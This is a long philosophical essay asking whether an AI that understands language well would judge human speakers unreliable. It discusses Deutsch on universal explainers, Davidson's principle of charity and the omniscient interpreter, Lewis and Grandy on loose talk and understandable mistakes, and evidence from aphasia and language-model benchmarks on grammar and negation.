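The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people can understand anything that can be understood. The forum thread *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack speed or memory, we can add more, as people have done for centuries with pencil and paper and now do with computers. If they lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, he argues, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch thinks is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

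The first half of this argument relies on an idea from the theory of computation, that a universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the brain is a universal computer. For instance, few people can tell at a glance whether forty nested brackets all close, but anyone can check with a pencil, by adding a stroke for each opening bracket and crossing one out for each closing one.

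Yampolskiy uses the same branch of theory to argue the opposite. A machine with a small fixed memory can't check whether brackets match if they can be nested to any depth, but a more complex machine can. He thinks the gap between people and a superintelligence is roughly like the gap between these two machines. But he concedes that this is a practical gap, and that people would be in the same class as a superintelligence if they had infinite time. He and Deutsch therefore disagree less about what is possible in principle than their conclusions suggest.

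When an interviewer for TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022) asked whether AI could explain itself at a level people can understand, Deutsch said yes, but added that this would be a step away from a machine that really thinks. In the book he writes that chatbots could become much better at imitating people without getting any closer to thinking, because he expects the ability to explain things to arrive in a single jump. Someone who believes this has no reason to accept the bundling claim.

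A commenter in the *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* thread objected that working something out on paper isn't the same as understanding it. The commenter could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic in kindergarten, but would have had no idea why anyone would want to, and nobody could have explained what group theory implies for semiconductors. This seems right, and it weakens the argument about pencils. Paper greatly extends what a person can calculate, but it extends what they understand only when the important part is short enough to hold in their head.

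In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel raised a more awkward objection. Between 21 and 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national survey of adult literacy, and he said people at that level can't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could in principle. He argued that a problem affecting so many people can't be a defect of the brain, so it must come from what they have learned and what they want to learn. He mentioned someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, and relatives who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

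Patel answered that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, which is surprising if differences in ability come from learning. Deutsch suggested that twins might share some trait, unnoticed by researchers, that leads adults to treat them alike. That is possible, but he didn't suggest what the trait might be.

The same issue came up in an online debate about whether a superintelligence could be to people as people are to ants. One participant held that a motivated, intelligent human with enough time and the right tools could grasp anything. Another asked whether this was true of someone with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90. If the ability appears at a particular score, there ought to be some reason why a person ten points lower lacks it altogether, while a person ten points higher gains only speed. Otherwise, either no human has the ability or it comes in degrees, in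 which case an AI could have more of it than the most intelligent person.

This objection avoids the problem with the figure of 250, because many people score 80 or 90 and testers can compare them. Deutsch can reply that everyone has the ability in full unless they have brain damage. That reply is consistent, but it implies that nearly everyone could learn quantum computing, which the literacy figures make hard to believe without strong evidence. It seems more likely that people have the ability to different degrees.

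Conitzer considers a milder possibility than Deutsch's, in which an AI understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one of them after a lifetime of study. People would be clearly inferior, but with a lot of effort and help they could still usefully weigh in on its decisions. He doubts this will happen, partly because humans appeared so recently that it would be odd if they were already near the limit of possible intelligence. He also notes that a century after developing quantum theory, physicists still have little intuitive grasp of it. That evidence could support either side, since physicists have nevertheless used the theory very successfully.

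Time would be a problem even if Deutsch were right. Suppose it takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to learn the reasons behind one of an AI's decisions. A person could do that forty times in a career. If the AI made a thousand such decisions a year, a thousand people would have to study full-time to keep up. A mayor or a voter would still understand almost none of the decisions, even though the group together understood all of them.

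Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why difficulty communicating would matter if such an AI held political authority. The philosopher John Rawls held that rulers must be able to justify their power with reasons all citizens can follow. Central banks already know more about money than voters do, but legislatures can monitor them and take back their powers. Rost argues that such oversight depends on rulers and citizens having roughly equal mental abilities. He thinks that if citizens couldn't follow the AI's reasons, better institutions wouldn't solve the problem, and political philosophers would need a new theory of legitimacy.

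### A difference of kind

Yampolskiy begins his paper with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we couldn't understand him, and later adapts it to say that if a superintelligence explained itself, we wouldn't understand it. Enzo Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reads the remark as being about what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the shared activities that give words their point. The lion could have all the vocabulary and grammar it needed, and we could match its words to what it did, but we wouldn't share the life in which those words mattered. The obstacle isn't a difference in intelligence, so making the lion cleverer or stupider wouldn't help. If there is a problem of this sort with AI, it would arise even with a system that reasoned exactly as well as we do.

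The philosopher Constant Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, thinks that experiments could help show whether there is such a gap. He starts from Paul Grice's view that communication in the full sense requires speakers to let their listeners see what they intend. Suppose Ludo secretly leaves Merel's handkerchief at the scene of a murder. The detective may then suspect Merel, but Ludo hasn't told the detective anything. To do that, he would have to make his intention visible, for example by looking the detective in the eye and throwing the handkerchief down. Listeners depend on this openness to understand what speakers only imply, as when a remark about the barometer is meant as advice against taking the boat out.

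Bonard proposes that researchers list the mental abilities that genuine communication requires and test AI systems for them, much as psychologists test people. If a system did as well as people, that would be evidence that it could genuinely communicate. Researchers wouldn't need to understand how it worked, just as nobody needs to understand brains to know that people communicate. He admits that a system might pass by exploiting a shortcut in the test. He also suspects that comforting a grieving friend may take real feeling, which behaviour might not reveal.

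An AI that never made basic language errors would do well on the tests of interpretation, since by definition it wouldn't miss what speakers meant. Bonard's approach would then give us some reason to treat it as a partner in conversation, no matter how much better it reasoned than we do.

Fenoglio denies that any test of behaviour could settle the matter. He follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means taking on a commitment. Others may ask for your reasons and hold you responsible if you were wrong. Fenoglio argues that in a conversation with a language model, only the human can be held to what they say. People judge whether the model's answer is correct and are accountable for acting on it, and the answer counts for something only if people take it up. If an engineer relies on a figure from a model and the bridge cracks, the engineer is responsible.

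He holds that greater capability wouldn't change any of this and would only make it easier to forget. But he leaves open whether artificial systems could take on commitments within some future institution.

This account gives no reason to think that communication would be hard, since Fenoglio accepts that people interpret what models produce and use it in their own reasoning. But the account has an odd consequence for the idea that an AI might find people unreliable. A model that marked somebody's statement as false would have no standing to hold that person to anything. It would only have produced a sentence that people could accept as a criticism or ignore. That may be correct, but it would be little help to someone whose insurer used the model to decide which claims to pay. The model could still give the claimant's word almost no weight, and the claimant wouldn't get the money.

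## The view that a competent listener would find most ordinary talk true

An AI would have to know what people were claiming before it could decide that they were wrong about most things. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) arrived at the principle of charity by asking how a listener could work out what a speaker is claiming.

### Working out words and beliefs together

Davidson started from a thought experiment by his mentor, W. V. Quine. A linguist visits people whose language no outsider has ever learned, so she has to go by what they say and what is happening when they say it. When a rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai!", she guesses that this means something like "Look, a rabbit!"

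Davidson called his version of this task radical interpretation. His linguist can tell when a speaker holds a sentence to be true, but she doesn't know what the sentence means or what the speaker believes. Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. The man may say "Gavagai!" because it means "rabbit" and he thinks he has seen one. But he would say it at the same moments if it meant "fox" and he took every rabbit for a fox, or if it meant "Here comes my grandmother" and he thought she had come back as a rabbit. So the linguist can't work out either his beliefs or the meaning of his words without already knowing the other. Similarly, if you know only that two numbers add up to ten, any guess about one will fit as long as you change the other to match.

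She solves this problem by assuming that the man believes what she would believe in his place. She can see a rabbit and he is looking the same way, so she takes him to believe that there is a rabbit. That leaves only the meaning to find. She can conclude, for now, that "Gavagai!" is true if and only if the speaker can see a rabbit at the time.

Interpreting longer sentences requires another assumption. Suppose people accept a certain long sentence exactly when they accept both of the shorter sentences inside it. The sound joining them probably means "and", but only if the speakers are logical enough not to accept both parts and reject the whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls the assumption about rabbits the principle of correspondence and the assumption about logic the principle of coherence. Together they make up the principle of charity.

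Despite its name, the principle of charity is a requirement for understanding speakers, not a kindness to them. If a linguist allowed that a speaker might be wrong about every rabbit, "Gavagai!" could mean anything, and the linguist would have no evidence of its meaning. As Davidson wrote, "If we want to understand others, we must count them right on most matters" (quoted in Mantykoski 2006, *Untranslatable Languages*).

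Once the linguist has made a start, she can find mistakes. Reynolds (1993), in *Skeptical hypotheses and 'omniscient' interpreters*, gives the example of Sam, who behaves towards a piece of wax as he usually does towards apples. The wax looks like an apple, so the sensible conclusion is that Sam wrongly believes there is an apple on the table. The linguist keeps adjusting the meanings and beliefs she attributes to people in light of each other until the whole account fits what they do.

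A chatbot doesn't learn English this way, and neither does a child. Davidson once wrote that all understanding of another person's speech involves radical interpretation, but Ellis notes that he later abandoned this claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he was describing what a person would need to know to understand a speaker, not how the mind stores that knowledge. So his point still applies to an AI that learned English by predicting text. If the AI interpreted people's words in a way that made them wrong about cups, stairs and rabbits, it would most likely have misread them.

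Ellis's deeper objection is to Davidson's assumption that an interpreter could in principle find out everything a person believes. Davidson relies on this assumption when he draws conclusions about what beliefs are from what an interpreter could find out about them. On an older view, beliefs are private states inside the mind, and nothing guarantees that an outsider could discover them. Ellis finds that Davidson gives almost no argument for preferring his view to the older one. This is a gap in Davidson's case, but it doesn't help the pessimist, who starts by supposing that the AI understands people.

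### A listener with no false beliefs

Two people who both think the Sun goes round the Earth will have no trouble understanding each other on the subject, though their shared belief is false. Ward (1989) reports in *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument* that the philosopher Jonathan Bennett made this point against Davidson. Bennett suggested that an interpreter whose beliefs were mostly false could understand a speaker who had the same false beliefs.

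Davidson had an argument meant to close the gap. He first used it in 1975, and two years later he set it out roughly like this:

1. There could be an omniscient interpreter, a being with no false beliefs that works out what others mean and believe in the way the rest of us do.
2. Anyone who interprets a speaker correctly must agree with most of the beliefs they find the speaker to have.
3. So the omniscient interpreter would agree with most of our beliefs.
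4. Everything the omniscient interpreter believes is true.
5. So most of our beliefs are true.

He was arguing against the sceptic who thinks all our beliefs about the world might be false at once, as they would be if a demon were deceiving us.

Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in 1985 that the first premise is only that such a being is possible. If Joan would be able to run a mile in six minutes if she had a personal trainer, it doesn't follow that she can do so now. Similarly, if an omniscient interpreter would agree with most of our beliefs, that may be because the world would have to be very different for such a being to exist, and more of our beliefs might be true in that world than in this one.

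Reynolds answers by imagining a world that differs from ours only in having an omniscient interpreter and whatever else its existence requires. People there have the same bodies and surroundings as we do, so they have very nearly the same beliefs. The interpreter finds most of those beliefs true. Since the two worlds hardly differ, most of our beliefs must be true as well.

Reynolds then has to defend the idea that one could add such a being to any world. Physics may limit what anyone can know about particles, and perhaps nobody can know a free choice in advance. He replies that the interpreter needs to know only the facts that bear on what people mean, and can interpret them long after they have finished talking. Bruce Vermazen had a subtler worry. Davidson believed that different accounts of a person's beliefs can fit all the evidence equally well, and that there is then no fact about which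 is right. Yet there seems to be a definite fact about what an omniscient being believes, namely everything true. Reynolds thinks this difficulty has little to do with omniscience, because if it's simply true that Sam believes a rabbit is running by, there seems to be a fact about what Sam believes too.

Kirk Ludwig has a simpler reply. According to Edward (2026), in *Summary of some responses to Donald Davidson's omniscient interpreter argument against skepticism*, Ludwig argues that a sceptic can accept that interpreters have to agree with the people they interpret, but deny that an omniscient interpreter is possible. If we were wrong about almost everything, a being that was right about everything couldn't make sense of us. This reply seems fair, because someone who isn't already sure that our beliefs are mostly true has no reason to grant that such a being could interpret us, even if,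 as Davidson says, there is nothing absurd in the idea of one.

Davidson withdrew the argument in 1999. He regretted the example because it caused complications and misunderstandings, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was never crucial to his thinking. He still believed that our most basic beliefs are about whatever causes them and so can't all be false.

In *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter*, Silcox (2007) argues that people have underrated Davidson's argument. Silcox denies that Davidson assumed an omniscient interpreter actually exists, and thinks the argument seems implausible because of the suggestion that such a being would discover beliefs by the same methods as a fallible person. That does sound odd, because a being that knew everything wouldn't need to observe people to learn what they believe. Silcox's solution is an ambiguity theory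 of belief, on which the word "belief" has more than one meaning. Goldberg (2003) defends a weaker conclusion, that most of our beliefs are true but might not have been, and considers that enough to answer the sceptic.

Davidson needed the omniscient interpreter to get from agreement to truth, but an AI deciding whether people are reliable doesn't, because it goes by its own beliefs, as everybody does. If the second premise is right, the AI will agree with most of the beliefs it attributes to people. It will therefore count those beliefs as true even if they are false, just as Bennett's two deluded speakers would consider each other reliable.

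### Must a listener agree?

The argument therefore depends on the second premise, and Bennett offered a way to argue against it. We can imagine a being with no false beliefs, and we can also imagine that most of our own beliefs are false. If such a being could still understand us, then understanding doesn't require agreement. A pessimist about AI might similarly say that a superintelligence will understand us and find most of our beliefs false, and conclude that Davidson was wrong.

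Ward replies that Bennett assumes what is in dispute by saying we can imagine that most of our beliefs are false. Ward is right, but anyone who rejects Bennett's conclusion simply because Davidson's premise rules it out makes the same mistake, since that premise needs its own support.

Davidson supports this view with an example about the weather. To believe that a cloud is passing in front of the sun, a person needs many other beliefs about clouds and the sun. Reynolds tests this by imagining someone who knows no modern science and has wild ideas about what clouds and the sun are made of. This person still knows that clouds bring rain and shade, that the sun gives light and heat, that both are too far away to hit with a stone, and that the sun keeps its shape better than clouds do. If the person lacked those beliefs too, and denied that clouds appear in the sky or have irregular shapes,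 it would be hard to see why anyone would translate their word as "cloud".

Reynolds also considers the strongest example he can construct of a person who is wrong about everything. Aliens raise copies of people, each floating in empty space thousands of miles from any ordinary object, while machines give their bodies exactly the sensations they would have had on Earth. It seems to one of them, a woman, that she gets into a car and drives it, but there is no car and she doesn't move. It's natural to say that all her beliefs about her surroundings are false.

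Reynolds disagrees. If the woman doesn't "step out of the way" of a car, the machines hurt her, and if she doesn't "eat", she goes hungry. A full description of the machinery would be too long and technical for her to act on, while her own beliefs guide her well, so he concludes that they are true beliefs about the machinery she deals with. He admits that a useful belief can be false, and offers what he considers a better reason. Suppose someone warned you and then put you in the same position for five minutes. You would seem to be standing on a city street in the rain, but you wouldn't believe it was raining. So a person's present sensations and movements don't settle what that person believes, and without that evidence there is little ground for saying that the woman believes in cars like ours.

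Many readers will still think she is deceived, but Reynolds compares her with George Berkeley, whose case is easier to judge. In the eighteenth century, Berkeley denied that matter exists and held that God causes our sensations directly, yet he didn't conclude that other people were wrong about whether they were sitting at dinner. An AI could likewise have a far better theory than ours of what tables and plates are and still agree that the table is laid.

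This view sets no limit on how ignorant a listener may find us. Reynolds notes that an interpreter can know a great deal about a topic and find that her subject has no beliefs about it at all. The philosopher Timothy Williamson imagined Martians so intelligent that people couldn't understand most of what they said. These Martians told us that English had equivalents only for their duller expressions. Mantykoski defends Davidson against this example by distinguishing intelligence, which comes in degrees, from rationality, which every user of a language has. The Martians' hardest concepts might be too difficult for us, as a physics paper is for most readers of English, but we would be no less rational than they are. They might decide that we had nothing to contribute on most subjects and still find us usually right about everyday matters, such as where we had left the car.

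### Speaking a language at all

People can say things they don't believe, so showing that their beliefs are mostly true doesn't show that their talk is. David Lewis addressed talk more directly in *Languages and Language* (1975), where he asked what makes a language the one a group speaks, given that any string of sounds could have had any meaning. His answer was that the group has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. Its members try to say only sentences that are true in the language, and they expect the same of one another, so they tend to believe what they hear.

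People can lie in English and still speak it, because conventions have exceptions. But suppose the people of some town said "It's raining" as often in sunshine as in rain, and used every other sentence with the same disregard for whether it was true. They wouldn't be speaking English, and an AI that took them for English speakers who lied all the time would have misunderstood them.

Lewis defined truthfulness as trying to say what is true, so a man who sincerely thinks the Earth is flat and says so is truthful in Lewis's sense, though he is wrong. Lewis's convention rules out a population that mostly lies, but it doesn't limit honest mistakes. Davidson's account does.

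Trust, the other half of the convention, raises the question of whether an AI could speak English with us if it believed nobody. It could at least understand English. A detective who listens in on a gang can learn its slang without believing anything the members say, because they believe one another and act accordingly. But the detective depends on that trust, because if the members stopped believing one another too, their words would soon be useless to everyone.

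C. A. J. Coady makes a parallel argument in *Testimony* (1992). David Hume held that we believe other people's reports because experience has shown that they usually match the facts. Coady points out that, if Hume were right, we might have found that they didn't match at all. He asks us to imagine explorers on Mars who discover that Martian reports have no connection with what is going on. The explorers couldn't know that these noises were reports, because to translate one as "There is a tree in the garden", they would need to see some link between the noise and trees or gardens, and there isn't any. So wherever people have a practice of reporting things, their reports must match the facts to some degree.

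Coady's argument rules out only a complete mismatch between what people say and the facts, so much of what they say could still be false. Once the explorers had learned the Martian words for "rain", "yesterday" and "hill" from simple cases, they could understand a Martian who said that it rained behind the hill yesterday, go and look, and find dry ground. They could find the same Martian wrong about the next hill and the one after that. The argument mainly supports the reliability of what people say in the kinds of situations where words get their meaning, but people also use those words in many other situations.

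Davidson doubted that understanding depends on shared conventions. In a review of his work, Bennett discusses a speaker who uses "connive" to mean "conspire". The listener notices the mistake and understands him anyway, although the two share no belief about what the word means. An AI that took the word in its dictionary sense might accuse the speaker of a false claim he never made.

### Three o'clock at 2:58

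Much of what people say is loose talk. For example, someone on a station platform asks the time at 2:58, and a stranger says "It's three o'clock."

In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), Lewis discussed the sentence "France is hexagonal", which is true enough by ordinary standards of precision and false by strict ones. The conversation determines which standards apply. Suppose you say that Italy is boot-shaped and I object that it isn't, because a boot doesn't have all those bays. If you accept my objection, we have raised the standards, and neither of us can then say that France is hexagonal. Lewis observed that it's easier to raise standards in this way than to lower them again. But raising them doesn't imply that you were wrong before I objected.

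An AI that had measured the coast of France to the nearest metre could win every argument of this kind. People would probably concede that, strictly speaking, it was right. It would then have a long list of people who had admitted an error, though hardly any of them would have been mistaken about France.

Peter Lasersohn gives a different account in *Pragmatic Halos* (1999). He holds that if Mary arrived a few seconds after three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is strictly false but close enough to the truth for the purpose. The strict meaning of each expression has a halo of other things that differ from it only in ways that don't matter in the context. For "three o'clock", the halo might include all the times between 2:55 and 3:05. The sentence is acceptable if it would be true of something in the halo. A word such as "exactly" shrinks the halo, so "Mary arrived at exactly three o'clock"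 is riskier to say. Similarly, "The townspeople are asleep" is fine if a night watchman is awake, but "All the townspeople are asleep" allows fewer exceptions.

Lewis and Lasersohn disagree about whether the stranger's sentence is true. But on either account the stranger claimed only that it was about three, so an AI that recorded the stranger as wrong about the time would be making a basic language error.

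How loose an answer can be depends on what the listener needs it for. At 2:58, "It's three o'clock" is a bad answer if the person on the platform is trying to reach a bank that closes at three, because they may go home when they could have run. A good listener has to take such needs into account, and also recognize claims that are false even when read loosely. "Antibiotics cure colds" is one such claim, and so is "The Earth is flat", though "Holland is flat" is acceptable as loose talk. A listener who treated every false claim as loose talk would find people extremely reliable, but would misunderstand them as badly as one who made no allowance for looseness.

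### Understandable mistakes

Richard Grandy gave an example in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973) that shows how charity can go too far. Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." He can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, who isn't a philosopher. The only man at the party who is drinking a martini is out of sight in the garden, and he is a philosopher. A listener who wanted to make Paul's beliefs as true as possible would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. But Paul doesn't know that man exists. He is talking about the man he can see, and he is wrong about both the man's drink and his profession.

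Grandy proposed replacing charity with his principle of humanity. An interpreter should suppose that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected with one another and with the world much as her own are. She should ask what she would believe if she had seen and heard what the speaker has, and expect the speaker to believe that, even if it's false. In the martini case, anyone looking from the doorway would have taken the water for a martini.

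Reynolds thinks Davidson saw no need to choose between the principles of charity and humanity, because he thought that the way to make people intelligible was to find them right. When people talk about rabbits, the two principles give similar results. For subjects further from what people can see, humanity gives better results, but in practice Davidson's interpreter can do much the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the interpreter is freer to find a speaker wrong when the sentences the speaker accepts are further removed from the speaker's situation.

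Claims about causes usually go beyond what people can directly observe. For centuries Europeans thought that bad air from marshes caused malaria. They were right that people who lived near marshes caught fevers and that draining the marshes helped, but the cause is a parasite carried by mosquitoes, which breed in the water. Someone who understood these people perfectly would agree with them about the marshes, the fevers, the seasons and the smell, but would still say that their theory was false.

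The principle of charity implies that a very large number of a person's beliefs are true, but it can leave open whether most of their beliefs about a given subject are. Nobody has a good way of counting beliefs, so Reynolds reads "most" as broad agreement on many important topics rather than as an exact share. A rough count still shows how little the overall share may reveal about particular subjects. Imagine a woman with 10,000 everyday beliefs, of which 99 percent are true, and 200 beliefs about medicine, politics and the economy, of which 40 percent are true. Of her 10,200 beliefs, 9,980 are true, or about 98 percent. An AI could accept Davidson's principle in full and still expect her to be wrong more often than right about those three subjects.

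What she says may be much less accurate than what she believes, because people seldom mention what everybody knows. Suppose that in a week she states one in a thousand of her everyday beliefs and one in four of her beliefs on the difficult subjects. She then makes 10 everyday claims, nearly all true, and 50 claims on the difficult subjects, of which 20 are true, so about half of what she says is false.

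I made these figures up, and only measurement can show how often real people are wrong about medicine or politics. The second calculation also makes ordinary conversation look less reliable than it is. All day, people tell each other things that only the speaker is in a position to know, such as "We're out of milk" or "I'm on the bus", and these are easy to get right.

The third step of the pessimistic argument covers badly supported claims as well as false ones. Most people who believe that the Earth goes round the Sun couldn't give an astronomer's reasons for it. They learned it from teachers and books, which is a good way to learn it if Coady is right about reports, but it also means their saying so adds little to what the AI already knows. Davidson's principle of coherence doesn't rule out badly supported claims. It requires people to be logical enough for their words to make sense, but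 someone can be that logical and still be very bad at weighing evidence.

Someone who takes antibiotics for a cold and feels better a week later may conclude that the pills worked. Colds usually clear up in about a week anyway, and antibiotics don't act on the viruses that cause them. A listener following Grandy's principle would expect the mistake, because most of us would be tempted to make it. The listener would also learn from the false claim that the person had been ill, had taken the pills and was now well.

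## Does skill with language come with skill at reasoning?

A listener can fully understand a neighbour who says "the antibiotics cured my cold" and also believe it. Recognising that the pills probably did nothing takes reasoning, and according to the bundling claim, an AI without basic language errors would be far better at that than people are. Some of the most direct evidence on whether language and reasoning go together comes from people who have lost one and kept the other.

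### Language and thought in the brain

A severe stroke can cause global aphasia, the loss of nearly all ability to speak or understand language. Mahowald and colleagues note that people with it may still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and handle complicated social situations. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) collect many such cases in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Patients with severe damage to their vocabulary and grammar have done formal logic, reasoned about causes, and worked out what somebody else believed. The researchers who tested them confirmed that the problem was in language itself, not just in hearing or moving the mouth.

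Brain scans also suggest that language and reasoning mostly use different parts of the brain. To find a person's language areas, researchers compare brain activity during reading or listening with activity during something similar that isn't language, such as a list of made-up words. Then they give the same person other tasks. The language areas respond when the person reads, listens, writes or talks, but hardly at all during sums, logic problems and even computer code, which has words and a strict grammar. Those tasks engage other areas, some of them right next to the language areas.

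All this shows that people can reason without language, but the bundling claim is that language brings reasoning with it. The counterexamples to that claim are people who talk normally but have trouble reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues mention people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes intellectual disability but leaves vocabulary and sentence-building close to typical, and people who struggle to solve problems after a brain injury but have kept full command of their language.

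Across the whole population, though, the two abilities go together. Vocabulary is one of the best single predictors of a person's overall score on an intelligence test, which may be why fluent machines strike people as clever. But this correlation doesn't require the two abilities to share machinery in the brain. Children who read a lot gain both vocabulary and practice at thinking, and a serious childhood illness can hold back both. Mahowald and colleagues call it a fallacy to infer good thinking from good language, and point out that people credited even Eliza, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, with intelligence. They also describe the opposite mistake of taking a model's lack of common sense as proof that it is bad at language.

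Their distinction between formal and functional competence rests on this evidence from the brain. Grammar and word meaning count as formal because the language areas handle them, while logic, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a story and social sense count as functional. A sentence in their paper shows the difference: "the better the syntax, the better the semantics." Models can tell a well-formed sentence of this type from a badly formed one, but they may still answer wrongly when told that the syntax has improved and asked what has happened to the semantics.

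*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) raises the objection that adults could use separate brain mechanisms for language and thought even if the two had developed together in childhood. Fedorenko and colleagues have some evidence against this. The separation already exists in young children, and deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign can go for years with almost no language yet still learn mathematics and reason about causes. However, some of their reasoning develops late, and missing out on language harms their thinking in other ways, because children learn so much about the world through it.

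In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull takes the stronger view that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. It's hard to see how that could be true of a patient who has lost language but can still do logic.

A language model learns its grammar, facts and reasoning almost entirely from text. Scans of human brains can't show whether a model acquires these together, but researchers can find out by training models on different amounts of text.

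### How much text grammar takes

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared models trained on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 million words with one trained on about 30 billion. One test was BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over." A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

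The models learned grammar quickly. About 90 percent of their improvement in syntax came within the first 10 million words. After 100 million words they were within 9 points of people on BLiMP, and the remaining billions of words added only 6 points.

Models needed much more text to learn what ambiguous pronouns refer to. Zhang and colleagues also tested Winograd schemas, puzzles that require everyday knowledge to interpret a pronoun, such as knowing how rent works to tell whether "he" is the landlord or the tenant. Scores on these rose noticeably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training text, though the results were noisy. Scores on tests of reading and inference also tended to improve fastest after the first billion words, and most were still rising at 30 billion.

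Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite research finding that children handle syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Thirty billion words is as much as 600 such children have heard in total.

Whether language comes early therefore depends on what counts as language. Grammar comes early, but a listener who never makes basic errors must also work out what pronouns refer to. That can take common sense, which seems to need at least a hundred times as much text as grammar. This gives some support to the view that mastering language requires wide knowledge of the world, though only as wide as an ordinary adult's.

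Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to train language models on either 10 million or 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a child hears. Bazin and colleagues reviewed the results and found that the best model scored 81 percent on the BLiMP grammar test with 10 million words and 86 percent with 100 million. Individual people agree with the official answers about 89 percent of the time, and their pooled answers are right 96 percent of the time. Models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples alone. On a test of these, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent, where guessing would score 50.

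The contest also tests whether models can follow what is happening. In one task, described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), somebody puts objects into numbered boxes and takes them out again, and the model has to pick the right contents of a box from five options. Small children can keep track of an object they see someone move. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models using the leaderboard for the 10-million-word track as it stood on 8 September 2026. They scored between 67 and 73 percent on BLiMP, but only 17 to 29 percent on tracking objects, where guessing would score 20, and 36 to 41 percent on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would score 37.5.

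These models scored lower on BLiMP than the earlier winner, perhaps because the organisers have since limited how often a model may reread its training text. A French model in *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) chose the correct sentence in 86 percent of pairs on a similar test of Quebec French grammar.

A defender of the bundling claim can correctly answer that none of these models has finished learning its language. The last part may be the slowest to learn. In *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a study of Romanian, grammatical accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. If going from 1 million words to 10 million adds five points, the next five take another 90 million words, and the five after that another 900 million. A model that lost its last grammatical errors this way would have read an enormous amount about everything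 else. It might know more than any person, but only because of what the text was about. The same number of words about kittens alone would presumably teach it a lot of grammar and very little medicine.

### Using grammar and judging it

Researchers have also disagreed about how to tell whether a model has made a mistake. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada showed several models 80 English sentences and asked whether each was grammatically correct. They concluded that the models tended to answer yes regardless and couldn't tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

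Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct also tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. People can speak a language well without being able to explain its rules. Hu and colleagues instead paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. The models had perfect or near-perfect scores on almost everything. The exception was centre embedding, as in "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped," which people also found hard, getting only 47 percent right.

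Hu and colleagues also asked the models the exact question that people had answered, with the same two choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, while two older models stayed near chance. Some of the human answers counted as mistakes may not have been mistakes. Dentella's team had marked sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 percent of the participants accepted them. If fluent adults disagree that much about a sentence, neither accepting nor rejecting it is a basic error.

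The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) largely sides with Hu and colleagues. Still, Leivada reasonably objects that tests using pairs of sentences hold models to a lower standard, since people can tell that a sentence is bad without seeing a good version beside it. Dentella and colleagues also kept to their wider conclusion in *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), arguing that even larger models don't comprehend language as well as people do.

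Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. In *Explain-then-Process* (2025), models wrote fluently but struggled to judge whether a sentence was acceptable, and smaller models struggled most. They typically began by paraphrasing the sentence, which often hid the feature they needed to examine. Native English speakers can have similar trouble explaining why "a big red bus" sounds better than "a red big bus". So skill at using a language doesn't guarantee skill at reasoning, even about that language.

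### Missing a "not" in 2026

Mishandling negation is the clearest case of a basic error that has lasted. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* tested models on pairs of questions, asked separately, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a correct answer to the second. The study counted only pairs in which the model had answered the first question correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated question 52 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40 percent of the time. For six models that anyone can download, the figure ranged from 37 to 71 percent.

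When the models did change their answer, they nearly always gave the right kind of thing, such as another city, so they had understood what the question was about. But the downloadable models made the mistake more often when they were more confident of the original answer, which is awkward for the bundling claim. Research on people suggests that a person first thinks of Madrid and then uses it to decide what to rule out, so being sure about Madrid ought to help. In these models, knowing the geography better seems to have made the "not" harder to follow.

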